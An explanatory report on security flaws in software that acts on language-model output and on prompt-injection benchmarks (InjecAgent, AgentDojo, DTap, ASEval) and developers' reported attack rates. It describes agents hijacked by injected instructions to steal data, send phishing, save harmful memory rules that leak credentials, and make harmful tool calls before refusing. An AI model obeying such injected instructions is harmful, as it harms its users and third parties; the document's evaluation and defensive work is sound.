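*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* searches public records for flaws that attackers can exploit only through something a language model does. Its dataset, LiLCVE, started with 2,888 recorded vulnerabilities in open-source AI software. Five security researchers read the descriptions, example attacks and patches, and kept the 116 records related to language models. Of these, 41 were of this kind. The other 75 needed no action by a model. In one of them, a malicious model file can run code as soon as someone loads it.

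| What the software does with the model's output | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Runs code or an expression that the model wrote | 20 |
| Runs a database query that the model wrote | 7 |
| Carries out a privileged action that the model chose | 7 |
| Displays the output without making it safe | 4 |
| Parses the output or passes it to other code unsafely | 3 |

The databases that rate these flaws classed 21 of the 41 as critical, a larger share than among the 75 other flaws. The abstract gives the difference as 15.5 percentage points, but the main text gives it as 28.8.

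Flaws that need a model may be more common than their small number suggests. The researchers left uncertain cases out of the 41, and the databases contain only published reports, so flaws in commercial agents may never appear there. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies paid for reports of flaws in their agents and then kept quiet about the flaws.

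A code-based rule also misses harm done through permitted actions, such as pasting a private file into an allowed reply. All the code may have worked as designed, so a developer who looked only for coding mistakes would find nothing to fix.

### Testing repairs with fixed payloads

LiLCVE also tested whether AI tools could repair the flaws. It combined five repair tools with four models and gave each combination a description of the flaw and the vulnerable software. Language models wrote the repairs, but the tests of whether the repairs worked ran without a live model.

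For each flaw, the researchers started with the published example attack and wrote variants that exploited the same mistake. They kept a variant only if it worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the developers' patched version. When an attack depended on a model's output or decision, they replaced it with the same harmful output every time. A repair succeeded if the software built correctly, blocked every attack and still passed tests of its ordinary functions.

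A test with a live model can pass even if the patch doesn't work. If the model produces the harmful output 10% of the time, a patch that does nothing will still pass a single test 90% of the time. A fixed payload makes the harmful output certain, as an assume-compromise test does, so the result depends on the patch.

The method caught flawed repairs that looked plausible. LlamaIndex, a library for connecting models to data, ran database queries written by a model, and a hostile query could create files. One AI-written repair rejected queries containing dangerous words, but it also rejected harmless queries that used those words as names. The developers had instead made the database refuse the dangerous operations. In a chat program that displayed unsafe web code from a model, another repair blocked three versions of the attack but missed one that took a different path through the software.

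On average, the tools repaired 25.8% of the flaws that needed a model's action, 10.8 percentage points below their rate for the other flaws in AI software. In the largest group of failed repairs, the software's ordinary functions still worked, but at least one attack still succeeded.

A passing test shows that a repair stopped the tested outputs from doing harm. It doesn't show whether an attacker could get a live model to produce those outputs, a question *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* explicitly leaves out. A live model could also produce a harmful output unlike any of the variants. This risk is probably greatest for repairs that filter words, because a model can express the same action in many ways. A repair at the point where the action happens, like the one in the LlamaIndex database, depends less on the wording.

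### Ordinary flaws that depend on luck

Security teams dealt with unreliable attacks long before language models. A race condition is a flaw that appears only when operations happen in a particular order, and an attacker may have to try many times to get the timing right. In 2024 the security company Qualys disclosed one in OpenSSH (CVE-2024-6387). On a 32-bit test system, Qualys needed an average of about 10,000 attempts to get the timing right and six to eight hours to gain full control of the machine.

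A single attempt therefore worked about 0.01% of the time, but the flaw was plainly a vulnerability and the developers patched it. An attacker could automate the attempts. The attack falls far short of a 50% minimum if one "reproduction" means a single attempt, but it could easily pass if one means running the attack program overnight.

The same ambiguity affects agents, because an attack that rarely works in a single email may be likely to work at least once in a long series of emails. OpenAI doesn't specify in its announcement whether a researcher may count such a series as one attack.

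The comparison is limited because the OpenSSH race came from an identifiable mistake, and correcting the code removed it. Retraining a model doesn't give the same assurance that an attack will stop working, so an agent's developer can get closer to that kind of fix by changing what the harness allows.

### Randomness in severity scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10, based on how hard they are to exploit and how much damage they can do. In version 3.1, attack complexity is high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. The OpenSSH flaw has high complexity and scores 8.1, but would score 9.8 if its complexity were low. Unreliability lowers the score, but a flaw that needs thousands of attempts can still be severe. Version 4.0 has a separate entry, called attack requirements, for conditions such as having to win a race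 condition.

CVSS has no entry for a measured success rate, and its categories are coarse. Nagaraja and Bahsi (*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, 2026) cite earlier research that found that version 3.1's ratings vary too little to distinguish individual attacks on language models. They therefore score whole attack paths. In their model of a hospital assistant, an attacker might have to take over a user's session and then inject a prompt, and the score combines the difficulty of both steps. This can show where a defence would block several paths, but the scores are still expert ratings, not frequencies observed in tests.

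OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, has developed a scoring system for agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March. It starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adds an uplift for the agent's characteristics:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

final score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

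The assessor gives each of the ten factors a value of 0, 0.5 or 1. One factor is non-determinism, the variation in an agent's actions when its input stays the same. The others include the agent's autonomy, tools and memory. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working example exists and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak protections to 0.67 for strong ones.

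Randomness raises an AIVSS score, whereas dependence on chance lowers the CVSS score that AIVSS uses as its base. OWASP's first worked example, in which an attacker injects instructions into an agent that can run code, avoids a direct conflict because the CVSS part treats the attack as low in complexity, with no special requirements. The base score is 9.4, and nine of the ten possible factor points raise it to 9.9. Another assessor could reasonably treat the model's randomness as a condition the attacker can't control. The same randomness would then lower the base score and increase the amount AIVSS adds to it.

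In that example, the non-determinism factor doesn't affect the reported score. Changing it from 1 to 0 lowers the unrounded score from about 9.92 to 9.87, and both round to 9.9. For a flaw with a base score of 5, the same change lowers the score by about half a point when the other inputs are the same and protections are weak.

OWASP argues that because agents can behave randomly, assessors must consider how likely an attack is to succeed as well as whether it is possible, but its scoring formula doesn't include a measured success rate. An injection that works 1% of the time gets the same score as one that works 99% of the time if the formula's inputs are the same. An agent that obeys an attacker every time can even score slightly lower than one that obeys occasionally, because its behaviour is more predictable. Developers who use these scores to decide what to fix first also need the measured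 success rate and the number of attempts behind it.

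## How agent security benchmarks treat the model

In 2024, InjecAgent reported that prompt injections hijacked an agent built on GPT-4 in 24% of cases, and AgentDojo reported 48% for an agent built on GPT-4o. The two benchmarks run different parts of the agent and count successes differently, so these rates don't show that GPT-4 was the safer model.

### InjecAgent

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 cases. Every user request needs a tool whose results an outsider could influence, such as a search of product reviews. Thirty of the attacker instructions harm the user directly, for example by unlocking the front door, and the other 32 steal private data and email it to the attacker.

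No tool runs during the test. The model receives a prepared context in which the agent has already made the right tool call for the user's request, and the tool's response contains the attacker's instruction. Direct-harm tests have a single step, and the attack succeeds if the model's next action is the harmful tool call. Data-theft tests add a second step. If the model calls the tool that fetches the data, GPT-4 writes a plausible tool response, and the attack succeeds only if the tested model then sends the data to the attacker.

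The agent built on GPT-4 fetched the data in 32.7% of theft cases. When it did, it sent the data 97.7% of the time, so 31.9% of thefts succeeded. Adding a fixed sentence that told the model to disregard its earlier instructions raised the overall attack success rate against the GPT-4 agent from 23.6% to 47.0%. The same sentence lowered the rate against Claude 2 from 11.4% to 3.4%.

These rates leave out invalid outputs, such as text that the agent's software couldn't parse. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 500 are valid and 100 obey the attacker. The attack success rate is 20% among valid outputs and 10% among all outputs. Zhan and colleagues publish both figures but prefer the one for valid outputs, because a garbled response isn't evidence that the model resisted. Their preference is sensible for judging the model, but software that can't parse a harmful call won't carry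 it out, so the 10% is closer to the risk from that particular agent.

The researchers acknowledge that their attacks are simple. Each takes at most two steps, and the attacker's instruction appears without any ordinary review or email text around it.

### AgentDojo

Three months later, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) objected in *AgentDojo* that InjecAgent gives the model one piece of hostile data without testing how the agent plans its work. In AgentDojo, the agent starts with only the user's request and has to choose its own tools. The tools are simulated, but they read and change stored data, so if the agent sends an email or transfers money, later tool calls return the updated mailbox or bank account data.

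The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals in four settings: office work, Slack, travel and banking. Pairing tasks with goals from the same setting gave 629 security cases. The researchers put the attack text where an outsider could write, such as in an email or on a web page. They also recorded a sequence of tool calls that solves each user task, so they could place the attack in material the agent was likely to read.

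AgentDojo uses code to inspect the stored data after each run and see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it reached the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a language model because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack a model judging the results. AgentDojo reports the share of user tasks completed without an attack, the share completed correctly under attack, and the attack success rate. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo also checks whether the agent can achieve each attacker goal when the user asks for it directly, which helps distinguish resisting an attack from being unable to carry it out.

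Some details of the original results affect how to read any AgentDojo score:

- The strongest fixed attack addresses the model by name. Calling GPT-4o "Claude" cut the success rate from 45.8% to 23.7%, so a tester who copies the attack to a new model without changing the name could make that model look much safer than it is.
- Against GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time. One travel goal, which required both booking an expensive hotel and emailing out personal information, never succeeded. The agent often did one of the two, and AgentDojo counted that as a failed attack.
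- A defence that let the model choose its tools before it read any outside text reduced attack success to 7.5%. Many user tasks only require reading, whereas the attacker usually needs to send or change something. In 17% of cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack, and this defence can't help there.

### AgentDojo-Inspect and later versions

Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could extend it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025) is the US government's version, from the body now called CAISI. It made four changes:

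1. It connected AgentDojo to Inspect, a general framework for running AI evaluations.
2. It fixed bugs in the tasks and removed some low-quality ones.
3. It added attacker goals that involve stealing large amounts of data, such as sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger.
4. It added a command-line environment to test whether an attacker could make the agent download and run a program.

CAISI also added a goal in which the agent sends a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is due to meet. CAISI reports that agents frequently followed the new malicious instructions. The original project has since adopted most of the bug fixes and the data-theft goals.

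These improvements also changed what an AgentDojo score means. *AgentDojo* in Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations, lists 14 attacker goals for the office setting, up from six. Its task counts add up to 944 cases without the command-line tasks and 1,014 with them. The table shows two results for the same version of GPT-4o under attacks with the same name.

| | Original leaderboard | Inspect version |
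|---|---|---|
| User tasks completed without attacks | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 50.1% | 49.4% |
| Attack success rate | 47.7% | 31.4% |

The agent was about equally useful in both versions, but the attack success rate differed by 16 percentage points. Part of the difference may come from the mix of tasks. The leaderboard figure matches 300 successes in the original 629 cases. Slack made up a sixth of those cases but probably about a third of the successes, and it makes up only about a tenth of the larger set. The Inspect version also uses a different control loop, so the harness may have contributed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate changed slightly in the other direction, from 7.3% to 8.5%.

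Testers also choose their own settings. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo at temperature zero, through a service that forwards requests to other providers, while Debenedetti and colleagues sent most requests directly to the models' official providers.

The Inspect version comes with one fixed attack from 2024. The stronger attacks that CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed aren't public, so a low score is weak evidence that a model would resist them.

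### The DecodingTrust agent platform

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack. Each copy gives agents the same tools as the real service, with the same names and inputs, and testers can reset each copy to a chosen state. After each run, code checks the state of the copies to determine whether the attacker reached the goal.

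AgentDojo's tools change stored data and its attacks appear inside emails and files, so Chen and colleagues are too harsh when they call it static and say it appends attacks to fixed tool outputs. DTap's advantages are that it is much larger and more closely resembles real services.

The platform's automated attacker can write to the services, the tool descriptions, the agent's skills or the user's prompt. It had up to ten rounds to develop each attack, adapting it to a stand-in agent such as GPT-5.1 running in OpenAI's Agents SDK. The researchers kept the attacks that worked and ran them unchanged against every other agent. An attacker who adapted to each of those agents might do better.

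The benchmark has 1,998 attacks by third parties, 1,878 attacks by the user, and 2,806 ordinary tasks. The harnesses in the table include OpenClaw (an open-source personal agent) and Google ADK (a toolkit for building agents).

| Harness and model | Third-party attacks that succeeded | User attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 28.9% | 86.3% |
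| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 26.9% | 80.8% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.5% | 46.5% | 36.2% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 38.6% | 78.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 51.0% | 85.3% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.7% | 59.6% | 83.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 46.7% | 58.8% | 80.5% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3 Pro | 55.7% | 47.9% | 87.0% |

Chen and colleagues call Claude Code the most robust agent against both kinds of attacker, but third-party attacks succeeded less often against OpenClaw with GPT-5.5. GPT-OSS-120B had the third-lowest success rate for third-party attacks, but it completed little more than a third of its ordinary tasks. The researchers say it complied with most attacks but often couldn't finish them.

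GPT-5.2 was less vulnerable in OpenClaw than in OpenAI's Agents SDK and almost as useful. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the harness strongly affects security. It probably does, but the comparison favours OpenClaw if the attacker developed most of its attacks in the Agents SDK.

The third-party rate also combines attackers with very different access. Among single-route attacks on Google ADK, 83.3% of those through skills succeeded, compared with 63.4% of those through tool descriptions and 26.7% of those through the services themselves. A stranger who can only send an email has only the last route, so the agent's overall rate of 55.7% is probably too high for that attacker.

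The runs also support scoring agents on their actions instead of their replies. Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits often made a harmful tool call and then refused the request. A judge that read only the final message could have counted those attacks as failures.

### ASEval

*ASEval* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests a real installation of OpenClaw with 11 models. Each case runs in a fresh, isolated container with its own files and tools, and the user's messages follow a script. The benchmark has 742 ordinary conversations and 1,512 attacks.

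When an attack is supposed to come from a file or web page, the testing software returns the attack text in place of the real contents, but only if the agent opens that file or page. The model, harness and tools are all live, but the test skips the steps an outsider would take to plant the attack.

The judge is a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, which reads the whole record of the run, including the tool calls. Ma and colleagues compared its verdicts with a person's labels on 200 runs. The judge identified 48 of the 50 successful attacks and wrongly flagged five other runs. That is good agreement, although the same model also wrote the attacks. The judge's definition of success is broader than DTap's because it includes assisting an attack, for instance by writing a malicious script that never runs.

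Each attack ran three times, and the table shows averages across the 11 models.

| Attacks that succeeded in | Existing injection techniques | Techniques designed for agents |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three runs | 22.9% | 47.4% |
| At least two | 14.6% | 34.1% |
| All three | 8.9% | 21.8% |

The main figure of 47.4% is the success rate for an attacker with three tries. The success rate per run is a fairer comparison with a benchmark that runs each attack once. That rate is 15.5% for the existing techniques and 34.4% for the new ones. Each rate is the average of the three figures in its column, because an attack that works twice counts in two of the rows.

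Many of the attacks come from the user's own messages. Over three runs, attacks spread across several turns succeeded at least once in 51.3% of cases, attacks in a single user message in 40.9%, and attacks in a single tool result in only 13.6%. The tool-result figure is the most relevant for an email assistant whose user is honest.

Most of the agents completed more than 90% of the ordinary tasks. GPT-5.4, which had the lowest attack success rates, completed 85.0%.

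In one case, a planted document led all 11 agents to save harmful writing rules in memory. When the user later asked for an introduction for a new colleague, every agent put passwords and other credentials in it. Both steps took place in one conversation. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) found no benchmark up to April 2026 that tested attacks whose effects build up across separate sessions.

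### The benchmarks compared

All eight benchmarks in the table use a live model. A dash marks a point left out of the comparison.

| Benchmark | Tools | Start of the run | Attacks and repeats | Success and judge | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | None run; prepared or model-written responses | After the user's first tool call | Fixed; one result per case | Harmful tool call, identified by parsing the output | Quality of replies only |
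| AgentDojo | Simulated, with stored data | User's request | Fixed by default; one attempt | Attacker's goal reached; code | With and without attacks |
| DTap | Working copies of real services | User's request | Developed on a stand-in agent, then fixed | Attacker's goal reached; code | Separate ordinary tasks |
| ASEval | Real, in a container | Scripted conversation | Fixed; three runs | Harm done or assisted; language model | Separate ordinary tasks |
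| WASP | Copies of websites | User's request | Fixed | Attacker's goal reached; attempts counted separately | — |
| RedTeamCUA | Virtual computer and copies of websites | Injected page or the beginning | Fixed; any success in three runs | Harm done; scripts | — |
| b3 | None run | Prepared context | Fixed; average of five runs | Next output scored from 0 to 1 | Not in the score |
| SkillSafetyBench | Real coding agents | User's request | Fixed; some cases run three times | Coded checks, with a language model as a second opinion | — |

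None of them is an assume-compromise test, so if the model refuses every attack, any permission check goes untested.

### What developers report

AI companies publish their own prompt injection results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. According to VentureBeat, the card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, breaks down the results by where the agent works, how many attempts the attacker gets and whether safeguards are on.

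| Where the agent worked | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Graphical interface, with extended reasoning | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface, with extended reasoning | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface, with extended reasoning | 200 | On | 57.1% |

Anthropic could accurately have quoted any of these figures as the model's attack success rate. The breakdown makes them useful because a developer who expects persistent attackers can look at the rate for 200 attempts, and the last two rows show how much the safeguards helped.

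Another Anthropic card has separate sections for outside testers, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty. The model's safeguards matter as well as the attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as one model with different safeguards. Fable's additional safeguards restrict certain work in biology and cybersecurity, and could also stop an injection that asks for such work. A result for one may not hold for the other.

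OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 are harder to interpret. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the Sol version failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and 3.77% of indirect attacks, in which the instructions come from content the agent reads. The direct attacks came from GPT-Red, which OpenAI had trained the model to resist, so the 0.05% may not apply to an unfamiliar attacker. The indirect rate, about 75 times higher, is the relevant one when an agent reads a stranger's email.

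That 3.77% is an average over attempts in OpenAI's own test environments. It is not enough alone to work out how often an attacker with 200 tries would succeed or how much any safeguards outside the model helped. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 gave the highest success rate that any of its injections achieved, which is a different measure again, so nobody can rank the three companies' models from these numbers.

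Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning to the card's alignment section that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The warning applies equally to prompt injection results.

### Scores that cannot be compared

In ASEval, GPT-5.4 was the hardest of 11 models to attack. Even the techniques designed for agents succeeded in only 15.2% of cases, where a case counted as a success if at least one of three runs succeeded. In DTap, third-party attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 40.0% of the time. The two benchmarks used different harnesses, attacks and counting rules.

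GPT-5.2 allows a closer comparison because both benchmarks ran it in OpenClaw. In DTap, third-party attacks succeeded 35.6% of the time. In ASEval, the techniques designed for agents succeeded at least once in 30.5% of cases, but in only about 20.6% of individual runs, so accounting for repeated runs widens the gap. DTap kept only attacks that had already worked on a stand-in agent, which could explain some of the gap. The two benchmarks may also have used different versions of OpenClaw.

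Scores from the same benchmark are comparable if the testers used the same tasks, attacks, settings and counting rule. The harness should also be the same if the aim is to compare models. A difference between scores from different benchmarks is not enough to show which agent is safer.

For a reader to interpret its result, a benchmark needs to report at least:

- the exact versions of the model, harness and task set, with the agent's permissions, sampling settings and safeguards;
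- what the attacker can write, what they know about the agent, and where the run starts;
- whether the testers developed the attacks against this agent, how many attempts they had, and how they chose which attacks to keep;
- the number of runs per case, the rule for counting a success, and the treatment of invalid outputs and interrupted runs;
- who or what judged success, and how often a check found the judge wrong;
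- how many attacks the agent started as well as how many it finished;
- how often the agent completes ordinary tasks, and whether it can achieve the attacker's goals when the user asks for them.

Testers should report results for each attacker goal alongside the average. They can do this without publishing the attack text. CAISI, for example, kept its strongest attacks private but described how it developed and tested them.
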